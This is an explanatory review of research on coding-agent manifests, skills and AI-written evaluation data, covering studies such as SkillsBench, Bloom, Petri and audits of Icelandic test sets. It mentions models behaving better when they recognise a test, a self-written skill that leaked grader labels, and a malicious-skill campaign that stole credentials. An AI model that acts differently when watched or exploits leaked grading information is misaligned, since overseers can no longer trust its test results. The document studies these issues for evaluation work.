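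Agents act on what they load. McMillan put a rule in CLAUDE.md that every new or changed function must begin with a fixed comment, and ran 1,650 sessions, some without any manifest. Without the rule, the agents never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions. With it, compliance did not detectably depend on the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule, the number of other files or a contradictory rule in AGENTS.md. The evidence that these factors have no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, and weaker for the other two. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function, though not steadily. Adding a fixed comment is about the easiest rule to follow, so the results may not hold for rules that require judgement.

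### The main experiment

An agent can follow a manifest faithfully and still do no better work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with four combinations of agent and model on two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks taken from bug reports and requests in 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a manifest. The researchers built the other set, CTXBENCH, from 138 tasks in 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had added manifests. An agent succeeds at a task if its changes pass all the tests.

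Each agent did each task once without a manifest and once with a manifest it had generated using its recommended command. On CTXBENCH, each agent also did each task with the developers' manifest.

| Success on CTXBENCH, % | No manifest | AI-written | Developers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
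| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

AI-written manifests lowered the average success rate by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change is statistically significant. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23% and 20%, and those increases are significant. The developers' own manifests raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%.

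In the direct comparison, agents succeeded more often with the developers' files than with the AI-written ones, averaging 62.0% against 57.8% (p = 0.038). The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about six tasks out of 138. The paper's introduction gives the margin as 7%, which is the relative difference. The paper makes four comparisons of success rates, and this result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. With GPT-5.2, the two kinds of file did equally well.

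### Why the files cost more and add little

Gloaguen and colleagues looked for an explanation in records of the agents' actions. The agents had not ignored the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a manifest mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a manifest, they also ran more tests and searched and read more files. GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text on SWE-bench Lite when it had an AI-written file.

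Some of that work was unnecessary. Deleting the section on testing from GPT-5.2's AI-written manifests lowered the average cost of a CTXBENCH task from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. The overviews didn't save any searching. Nearly all the manifests by three of the four models had one, but agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as they did without a manifest. GPT-5.1 mini took more because it searched for the manifest and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its input.

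Having stronger models write the manifests did not consistently help, which suggests that the problem was not simply that the agents were too weak to write good ones. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder received files written by the two stronger models, their success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CTXBENCH.

The better explanation is that AI-written manifests mostly repeat the project's existing documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating the manifests as usual, then deleting all other documentation and example code before the agents started work. AI-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The test left out Claude Code because of the cost. The researchers suggest that this result explains why some developers of poorly documented projects report that manifests help. But the test may overstate the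 benefit for those projects, because the agents that wrote the manifests had read the documentation before it was deleted. An agent would have less to summarize in a project that never had any.

A developer can add facts that the files don't contain. In the kitchenware shop example, a model could list the refund agent's order-lookup and refund tools by reading the shop's software, but nothing in the software shows that the owner wants to see refunds over £200.

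AI also drafted much of CTXBENCH, so its tasks should be treated with some caution. Many of the original requests were vague and most of the code changes came without usable tests, so an agent running GPT-5.2 wrote a standard description and new tests for each task. The researchers inspected all 138 tasks and edited the tests in 25, mostly because a test required some incidental detail, such as the exact wording of an error message. To check the method, they also rewrote SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, and GPT-5.2's success rate without a manifest rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. They conclude that the rewritten tasks are easier but fairer. However, a detailed description may also include some of the information the agent would otherwise get from a manifest, which would make manifests look less useful than they are with the short requests people usually type.

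### Two other studies of manifests

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla et al., 2026) found that agents worked faster with a manifest, with average run time falling from 163 seconds to 130 and the median from 99 to 70. Average output fell by 20%, from 5,745 tokens to 4,591. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes this as a 20% cut in generation costs, but input tokens, which make up most of an agent's usage, fell by only about 10% on average, and their median hardly changed. These savings still conflict with the higher costs reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, and faster runs are an improvement only if the work is as good.

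*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, on tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked with no manifest, with the project's own AGENTS.md, or with a set of wiki pages they could open as needed. Each agent repeated each task three times per condition, for 288 scored runs.

| Tasks passed, % | Nothing | AGENTS.md | Wiki pages |
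|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study could have missed a large effect. Khatri's simulation found that 17 tasks would reveal even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, so the results can't show whether a manifest adds two or four points. The study also didn't test /init drafts directly, because it used the projects' own AGENTS.md files. The wikis for two of the projects were machine-generated, though, and were about 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md files.

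Khatri's reading of the failures is more informative than the averages. He examined runs that failed only a few tests, where one extra fact might have changed the result, and found that the agents mostly failed because they lacked engineering skill. For example, one task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and tried again, a mistake that a summary of the repository would not have fixed.

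One possible reason for faster runs in the study is a warning in one project's AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the warning, 2.44 times with the AGENTS.md, and 1.67 times with the wiki page, which had the same content. The average time fell from 2,689 seconds without the warning to 2,066 with the AGENTS.md and 2,032 with the wiki page. However, Khatri found the pattern only after looking through the data, it rests on five tasks, and Codex didn't get faster. Still, one line about a slow test suite could plausibly save time, while a general instruction to run the tests costs money. A manifest's effect on cost probably depends on which of these lines it contains.

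Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because each chose tasks from the range that was informative for one family of agents. That explanation doesn't fit *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, which tested Codex and Qwen Code as well as Claude Code and found higher costs with all of them.

### Skills: large gains from curated text, little from the agent's own

The evidence is clearer for skills. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks for *SkillsBench* in areas such as finance, natural science and office work, each with a set of *curated* skills that experts prepared. They ran each of 18 combinations of agent software and model three times on every task. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

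The skills that helped most supplied a specific method the models would not otherwise have used. On a task about flood risk, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and gave the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Skills raised results in software engineering by only 11.6 points. This fits the weak results for coding manifests, since models already have much of the information such files contain.

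For three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote a skill using Anthropic's skill-creator. It was told not to solve the task. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Pass rate, % | No skills | Agent's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
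| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents' own skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, Li and colleagues audited a dozen runs, which they chose because the conditions differed sharply:

- **Unused skills.** With Codex and Gemini CLI, ten of twelve audited records contain no sign that the agent ever found the skill.
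- **Wasted effort.** In Claude Code, writing the skill could use up the run before the agent produced an answer. In one case, the agent had already made a correct file while preparing the skill, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task.
- **Confident mistakes.** One skill wrongly asserted that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both later runs used the script and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

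This audit explains only part of the results. The most common fault among the Codex and Gemini CLI runs was that the agent never opened the skill. That can't push the pass rate below its level without skills, so it doesn't account for their drops of more than 11 points. Some runs are also missing, three of 261 for Codex and eight for Gemini CLI. If these count as failures, as the fixed denominator implies, they explain only about one and three points of the drops, respectively. Ten days after the runs, Li and colleagues changed the grader for the 3D-scan task so that it accepts the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success among the agents' own skills was a leak, because the skill listed the faulty components in that particular task and the labels that the grader would check.

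An earlier version of SkillsBench found much less harm from self-written skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, quotes that version as finding a gain of 16.2 points from curated skills and a loss of 1.3 from self-written ones. The gain from curated skills has hardly changed between versions, while the loss from self-written ones has grown at least sixfold. It is safer to conclude that self-written skills failed to help than to rely on any particular estimate of the harm.

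The reported gain from curated skills is also biased, because SkillsBench kept only tasks on which skills made a measurable difference and took its skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, agents did slightly worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. The five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7 points on average.

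### Do other skill benchmarks agree?

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found almost the same pattern in investment management. Across eight models, the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with curated skills and 0.371 with skills the agent wrote for itself. These averages exclude a ninth model, which never finished a task. The 0.005 gain from self-written skills is not statistically significant, and the agents used 64% more tokens to get it.

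But the curated packages in Bek and colleagues' study contained more than text. They also included tested programs for calculations such as choosing an optimal portfolio, which agents in the no-skill condition didn't have. Curated skills raised the score by 0.472 on the simplest portfolio-optimization task and had no effect on a task that mostly involved extracting figures from company filings. A large part of the benefit may therefore come from working code, which a model can't replace by writing itself advice.

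*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) found, by contrast, that AI-written skills helped. It tested four ways of generating skills, each with six models, and always used the same agent to attempt the tasks. The agent solved 10.2% of the tasks without skills, between 27.3% and 31.1% on average with generated skills, and 74.5% with human-written ones. The best combination of method and model reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones.

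The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement. Zhong and colleagues adapted 17 of their 20 tasks from SkillsBench but kept only versions that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time without a skill can improve a lot with a mediocre one but can't get much worse. Their agent also used most of the generated skills, whereas the agents in the audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs did not.

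When a model graded the skills, the generated ones covered between 37% and 41% of the essential points on average, compared with 93% for the human-written ones. About a third of the human-written skills included scripts, but almost none of the generated ones did. Getting agents to open a skill didn't ensure success either, since the method based on Anthropic's skill-creator had the highest rate of use, at 84%, and the lowest average success.

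Feedback helped less than one might expect. Agents that revised their skills after trying the task averaged 31.1%, barely more than the 30.4% for a single draft. In another method, a simulated teacher that had access to the human-written skill answered the agent's questions with hints, and the average was only 27.5%. Zhong and colleagues also extended both methods to four rounds, on office tasks with Sonnet 4.6. Success with the teacher rose steadily, while self-revision helped once and then made the skills much worse. That category has only 17 test cases, so the results could easily differ on another set. They do fit the Nubank study, where an optimizer wrote better grading prompts once it had analysts' written reasons. An expert's answers can give a model new facts about the task, which it can't get by rereading its own work.

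### What the comparisons say about review

In most of these experiments, the AI-written text went from one model to another without a person reading it. The experiments therefore compare sources of text, but don't measure how much a reviewer would improve an AI draft, because no study tested the same draft both before and after a person corrected it.

It is also unclear whether people wrote all of the manifests and skills on the human side of the comparison. Using a detector, Gloaguen and colleagues found the developers' manifests much less likely to be AI-written than the generated ones, but they describe the developers' manifests as "likely to be human-written or edited", so some may be /init drafts that a developer cut down. SkillsBench screened its task instructions for AI-written text but describes no such screen for its curated skills, so some of those could also have started as a model's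 drafts. If so, an unknown part of the advantage of developers' manifests and curated skills comes from human review of AI drafts.

Researchers could measure the effect of human review by giving agents the same tasks with a raw AI draft, with that draft after a person had spent 20 minutes on it, and with a file that the same person had written from scratch in 20 minutes. A reviewer might improve a draft by deleting parts of it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out AI-written manifests for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documents don't cover. Someone who applied that advice to an /init draft would remove most of it and then add the missing facts, which is closer to writing a manifest than to approving one.

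People also want more from a manifest than passing tests. A team may want its own formatting, a ban on certain libraries or a note to the owner before an expensive action, and the tests may check none of these. McMillan's fixed comment would not have raised any agent's score on CTXBENCH, but every agent that wrote it followed the file's instructions. A manifest that doesn't affect the success rate can still be worth having if somebody has decided its rules matter.

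### Package and deployment manifests

AI systems also write the older kinds of manifest, which programs read by fixed rules. A developer can check the format of these files automatically, but a valid format guarantees very little. Suppose a model sets up the refund agent's software and writes this list of packages:

```
"dependencies": {
  "express": "^4.18.0",
  "refund-window-calc": "^2.1.0"
}
```

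The file is well formed even if the model made up the second name. If no package has that name, the installation fails and the developer finds out at once. It is worse if a stranger has registered the name, because then the installation succeeds and the shop may run the stranger's code.

Too much access is harder to notice, because extra permissions rarely stop a program from working. The refund agent only needs permission to read orders and issue refunds, but a deployment file that makes it an administrator of the whole payment account would pass the same functional tests.

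A format check can catch only some of the errors in a SkillsBench task's configuration file. Each file sets the task's internet access to none, unrestricted, or limited to listed addresses. The program that reads the file rejects unknown top-level fields, and rejects the third option if the list of addresses is empty. But it would accept unrestricted access for a task that needs no internet connection, because the setting is valid and only someone who knows what the task requires can tell that it is wrong.

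Running the generated files catches more problems. While building CTXBENCH, Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent write the commands that install each project's packages and run its existing tests. At least one test passed in 87% of cases, so about one setup in eight failed even this lenient check. These were setup scripts, not package manifests in the strict sense, and a successful run would not have revealed an untrustworthy package or an unnecessary permission.

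Skills carry the same risk because a skill folder can include programs as well as instructions. Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets from the people who installed them. The attack was deliberate, unlike a model's accidental invention of a package name, but a malicious skill can have a valid SKILL.md too.

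## How do AI systems write evaluation data, and does it measure what it should?

Every comparison of prompts or manifests relies on test items, and AI systems write many of those too. An agent running GPT-5.2 wrote the task descriptions and tests for CTXBENCH, the set of programming tasks Gloaguen and colleagues used to compare manifests. If the items are wrong, people can pick the worse prompt even when their statistics are sound.

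### From one sentence to 200 items

Most pipelines for generating evaluation data have similar steps. For the kitchenware shop, they might look like this:

1. State what the test should measure. The owner wants to know whether the agent applies her refund policy.
2. Supply seed material, such as the policy, some real requests from customers and a few finished items as examples.
3. Have a model write new requests, with instructions to vary the product, the problem and the customer's mood.
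4. Have a model write the answer key.
5. Have a model filter the items, for instance by discarding any that it finds unclear or whose answer it can't reproduce.
6. Remove near-duplicates. Thirty versions of "unused saucepan, bought 12 days ago" would count one easy rule thirty times.
7. Read a sample by hand.

The owner makes most of her decisions in the first two steps, before any item exists. The model that writes the key will fill in whatever she leaves unspecified, such as when the 30 days start. The filter probably won't flag that choice, since a model that interprets the policy the same way will produce the same answer. A person sees the items only in the last step, and then only a small sample. If ten of the 200 items share the flaw in item 87 and the owner reads 20 items at random, there is a 34% chance that she sees none of the ten.

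Perez and colleagues built an early pipeline for generating evaluation data with language models, described in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Their data includes about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 AI risks, such as a model seeking power it doesn't need. People wrote roughly a third of these questions. For the rest, a model received a description of the behaviour and some example questions, and wrote one new question at a time. In a separate request, a model labelled the answer that showed the behaviour, and crowd workers spot-checked the results.

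In 2024, researchers compared questions that people and a model had written on the same topics. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of that year, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on power-seeking and 88% of the model-written ones, a gap of 63 percentage points between sets that were meant to measure the same trait. Across all 16 topics, the average gap was 23 points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

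The gap doesn't show which set was better. A model judge gave the model-written questions a higher average quality score, 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2, and both sets contained defective questions. When the researchers had a newer model write the questions, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only after they gave it a list of topics from the human-written set. A good part of the gap therefore probably came from differences in topic, which a reviewer who reads questions one at a time is unlikely to notice.

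### Bloom and Petri

Multiple-choice questions ask a model what it would do. Newer tools put the model in a simulated situation and record what it does. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe one that starts from a *seed*, a configuration file with a description of a behaviour. An example is delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical beliefs. Bloom then works in four stages:

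1. Understanding: a model reads the description, along with any example conversations, and works out how the behaviour would show itself.
2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the model under test.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario. It writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls.
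4. Judgment: a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. There is no answer key, so the validity of the result depends on the scenarios and the judge.

To check the judge, the team labelled 40 conversations by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores came closest to the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next with 0.75. Opus's scores matched the human labels most consistently at the very low and very high ends, which helps when a threshold decides the result. But the team had already refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved their results. The 40 conversations also covered 12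 behaviours, and three or four conversations per behaviour are too few to measure how well the judge scores any particular one.

The team checked the scenarios by giving a model ten system prompts, each telling it to display an odd trait. They ran 50 conversations for each trait and another 50 with the unaltered model. Bloom's scores separated the two for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often, so there was hardly a difference to find. These results are encouraging, though a deliberately added trait is easier to detect than a slight, unintended tendency is to measure.

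The choice of generating model can change a test considerably. When Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, they kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that acted them out. For one trait, the gap between the altered and unaltered models was about six points when most of the models acted out the scenarios, but one point when GPT-5 did. They therefore ask people to publish the seed configuration, which includes the choice of models, alongside any Bloom score.

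Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs, while researchers use Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, to look for behaviours they might not have expected. An auditor model follows a short seed instruction and talks to the model under test, and judge models then score the conversation. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), people still did much of the writing. The developers brainstormed situations, drafted instructions, tried them on several models, read the conversations and revised whatever had gone wrong. They tested each model with 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new, and ran each instruction with two auditors, which produced 362 conversations per model. Three judges from different companies scored each conversation. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but *Petri 2.0* gives no figure for how well the judges agree with people.

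Much of the revision aimed to make the scenarios realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The developers rewrote seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes made Claude models show awareness of being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios also placed the temptation later and surrounded it with ordinary material, and some models missed it. When a model misses the temptation, a good score doesn't show how it would have handled it.

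The two tools now work together. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out. Anthropic says an add-on to that version, Dish, can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a person describes a behaviour, and models write the seed instructions and a detailed scoring guide. Petri then runs and scores the conversations.

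The correlation of 0.86 came from the 2025 version of Bloom, so it doesn't automatically apply to a scoring guide that a model has just written. The new version has separate commands for generation and testing, and users can edit the scenarios in between. A careful researcher would also read the scoring guide before testing.

### Icelandic test sets with and without human checking

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) measured validity more directly in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* They sampled items from 12 datasets used to test models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and very poor translations.

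| Test set | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | No rater found a valid item among 250 |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | Under 10% valid, from a sample of 28 |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation, with most names adapted | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions from Wikipedia | Under half valid |
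| IcelandicQA | GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia, then people checked and corrected them | Much better, with some errors |
| WinoGrande-IS | Human translation, adapted to Iceland | No severely flawed items |

EuroEval, a European project, and Miðeind, an Icelandic company, both rank models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, so the choice of model can't explain why one version has so many more bad items. Adapting names could also introduce errors. For example, a question about Louis Pasteur and bacteria in milk became one about "Louis Guðmundsson".

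In the audit, MultiWikiQA-IS and IcelandicQA come closest to testing human checking, since a model wrote both from Icelandic Wikipedia. One MultiWikiQA-IS question, paired with an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, is which couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal. The article mentions nobody of that name, but the answer key gives Salvör's parents. Crowd workers had earlier rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items from this dataset at about 2.68 out of 3. They were told to ignore whether a question was answerable, so their high rating could not reveal broken questions and is compatible with the audit's low one.

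Different models wrote the two sets, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the checking may not account for the whole difference. The raters often knew which sets were machine-made, and they didn't agree well on HellaSwag-IS, MMLU-IS or EuroEval's ARC, though on HellaSwag-IS they disagreed only about how bad the items were. Models also write better English than Icelandic, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for English test sets.

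People make mistakes when they write test items themselves, and items described as human work may also be machine-made. Belebele's creators say that fluent experts translated this multilingual reading test without machine translation. But the Icelandic version had a surprisingly low share of valid items, and one item translated the country Turkey as the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators did use machine translation.

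The audit didn't measure how much the flaws change the ranking of models. If errors lowered every model's score equally, the ranking would stay the same, but errors like the one in item 87, which favour the worse agent, might change it.

### CondaQA and DROP, written twice

A test can be too easy even if every item is valid. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) examined validity and difficulty separately. They had a model rewrite two English reading tests that crowd workers had written. CondaQA covers negation, and DROP covers quantities, with questions that require steps such as counting and subtraction.

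Both tests use small edits to catch models that rely on superficial clues. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too. A model that understands the passages should give different answers when asked whether he could play his guitar afterwards.

GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in 2024, wrote new questions and edits for the original passages. It did poorly with instructions based on those for the crowd workers, so the researchers designed new prompts that led it through the task in stages. Before writing a CondaQA question, it had to identify what the passage negated, reverse the negation and think about the consequences. It produced eight candidates per passage, and the researchers kept the first one to pass a series of checks by a model. They had to redo this work for each test. For instance, asking for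 several listed types of question improved the DROP questions but drastically reduced the validity of the CondaQA ones.

One of the researchers judged 421 questions and 926 edits in all. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. The same DROP prompt had reached 100% in a trial of 16 questions, a sample too small to be reliable. Paraphrases were mostly valid, but edits that added a reasoning step to a DROP question often weren't.

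The team then showed 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students the AI-written material and the human originals in random order, and asked them to choose the version that better met the guidelines.

| Which version was better, % | AI-written | Human-written | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 32.3 | 19.3 | 48.4 |
| CondaQA edits to what is negated | 38.7 | 35.5 | 25.8 |
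| CondaQA questions | 35.5 | 32.3 | 32.2 |
| DROP edits that add a step | 18.8 | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| DROP questions | 25.0 | 18.8 | 56.2 |

The AI-written versions usually did better, though sometimes only slightly, and the human versions did clearly better on DROP edits. Gill and colleagues also report results that include only the AI-written items that both they and the participant considered valid, and in those results the AI did better in every category. That comparison favors the model because it removes the model's failures but keeps the crowd workers'.

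The participants also judged 64.5% of the AI-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. The researchers think the AI's items looked better because they were simpler and followed the definitions closely. Crowd workers interpreted the guidelines more freely and sometimes added a flourish, which can look like a mistake in a side-by-side comparison.

In the last part of the study, the team ran five models on both versions of each test. They kept an AI-written item only if a team member had judged it valid and at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer. On CondaQA, they also counted how often a model answered a question correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. DROP's F1 score measures word overlap between an answer and the answer key.

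| Score, human-written → AI-written | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA, all four passages right | DROP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

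On DROP, every model scored about 17 to 24 points higher on the AI-written version. A test that is easier for every model can still rank them correctly, and the order on DROP F1 stayed the same. The order changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first in accuracy and Llama went from first to last at getting all four passages right. Someone choosing a model for work that depends on negation could have chosen differently depending on who wrote the test.

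The change in ranking is less certain than the drop in difficulty on DROP. The percentages for all four passages are consistent with totals of only 43 human-written and 44 AI-written groups, so one group changes a score by more than two points. Llama's fall of almost 15 points would amount to six groups.

Several things may have made the AI-written items easier. The human-written questions in CondaQA were considerably longer, and Gill and colleagues suspect that human-written items were also more varied and creative. They also wonder whether their prompts, which broke the task into neat steps, produced questions that models could solve the same way.

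Part of DROP's difficulty may come from a rule its crowd workers had to follow rather than from human authorship. They had to write questions that BiDAF, an older reading program, could not answer, and the AI-written version had no such requirement. Keeping only questions on which annotators agreed may also have removed some hard ones. A current model would probably write better questions than GPT-4-Turbo did, but it would also be better at answering them, so it isn't clear whether the gap would close.

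### Difficulty by eye

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that seem to contradict this. For the study, a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family wrote altered copies of problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, changing the story and the numbers but keeping the solution steps. For instance, it changed a 12-inch stack of six books at 80 pages an inch to a 15-inch stack of five notebooks at 90 pages an inch. Two other models had to approve each copy.

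Five students then examined 100 of the copies from each set. They judged 99 of the 100 correct in each case, and rated 93 of the GSM8K copies and 94 of the MATH copies equal in difficulty to the originals. Only one student saw each problem, so we don't know how often a second rater would have agreed. With one error in a sample of 100, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

The task was much easier than the one Gill and colleagues set. The model started from a problem written by a person and was instructed to preserve its structure, so most of the difficulty came from the original. A model that writes a question from scratch also has to create the difficulty.

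The students could judge only how hard a problem looked, but a model's success can depend on factors no reader can see. In the rest of the study, Lan and colleagues looked for one such factor, *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test items, or close copies of them, in training. They made models give the final answer immediately, without written reasoning.

Qwen2.5-Math, which had trained on these MATH problems, solved 49.3% of the originals this way but only 31.3% of the altered copies. On GSM1K, a set published after the model's training data ended, it solved 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the copies, a difference well within chance. The model did worse on the altered MATH problems because it hadn't memorized their answers, not because they were harder in any way a student could have noticed.

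When the models could write out their reasoning, they did equally well on originals and copies. This result supports the students' judgement for ordinary use and is better evidence than the ratings. To measure a test's difficulty, researchers have to give it to several models under the conditions in which they will use it.

### Tests that favour their author

A generated test can also be easier for the model that wrote it. A model tends to write questions it can answer, and its answer keys contain its misreadings. On item 131 in the shop's test, for example, a model that makes the same purchase-date guess gets the point.

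Filtering can add to the effect. If the model that wrote the questions discards every one it answers inconsistently, the remaining questions will suit it. Keeping only the questions it gets wrong would instead put it at a disadvantage on its own test.

Suppose models A and B each write a test, and both take both tests:

| Score | A's test | B's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 76 |
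| Model B | 74 | 76 | 75 |

A wins by six points on its own test, and B wins by four on its own. Anyone who saw only one of the tests would simply have learned who wrote it. A scores eight points higher on its own test than on B's, and B scores two points higher on its own than on A's, so the average advantage is

$$\frac{(80-72)+(76-74)}{2}=5$$

Averaging over both models cancels out any difference in difficulty between the tests. If A's test is three points easier for both models, A's eight-point advantage includes three points from the easier test and five from having written it. B's two-point advantage is the same five points minus three. But the scores would be the same if the tests were equally hard and A gained eight points from having written its own test while B gained two. The four scores are therefore enough to calculate the average advantage, but not how much each model gained.

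There is some evidence that this happens with real tests. Gill and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Maheshwari and colleagues, who report that models get inflated scores on tasks they generated themselves. Gill and colleagues therefore tested models from several families. Their results also allow a rough check, because GPT-4-Turbo both wrote the new items and took the tests. If the new items had strongly favoured it, it should have gained more than the other four models did.

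GPT-4-Turbo didn't consistently gain more than the other models on the items it wrote. Its CondaQA accuracy rose by 3.0 points, compared with an average of 7.8 for the others, while its DROP F1 rose by 22.5, compared with 20.4. The results for getting all four CondaQA passages right look more suspicious, since the three OpenAI models gained between 6 and 10.5 points while Llama and Qwen scored lower than before. This could mean that GPT-4-Turbo's items favour closely related models, but the number of groups is small and DROP F1 doesn't show the same split. The calculation above can't be done without a second set of items written by another company's model.

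CTXBENCH also tested GPT-5.2 on tasks that GPT-5.2 had written. Without a manifest, the model succeeded less often than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, so any advantage from writing the tasks wasn't large enough to put it first.

In behavioural tests like Bloom's, the bias could work in either direction. Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator in Bloom's comparison of 16 models. It might be lenient towards conversations that resemble its own, or it might be especially good at provoking other Claude models, which would make them look worse. Bloom's test for "self-preferential bias" measures whether a model favours itself when choosing between options, one of which is connected to it, so it doesn't measure this evaluator bias.

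### Where generated data is worth the trouble

Gill and colleagues advise against using language models to write new benchmarks for now, though they see promise where complexity matters less. Generating the items cost little, but the team paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, about $1.40 each, to find out which questions were unambiguous. That doesn't include the time one of them spent judging more than 1,300 questions and edits. Model-written data saves money only if people check less of it or can check an item faster than they could write one.

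Speed can matter more than cost. The Bloom team conceived, refined and generated test sets for four behaviours in a few days. Anthropic points out that evaluations generally take a long time to develop and can become useless once new models have trained on the items or become too capable for them. A pipeline can produce a new set whenever that happens.

However, test items are no longer fresh once people publish them. Lan and colleagues trained two models on paraphrased test problems and found that the models' scores on the original problems rose, while their scores on similar problems outside the training set remained stable. Changing the wording therefore doesn't protect an item once it has leaked, so Lan and colleagues kept their altered copies private.

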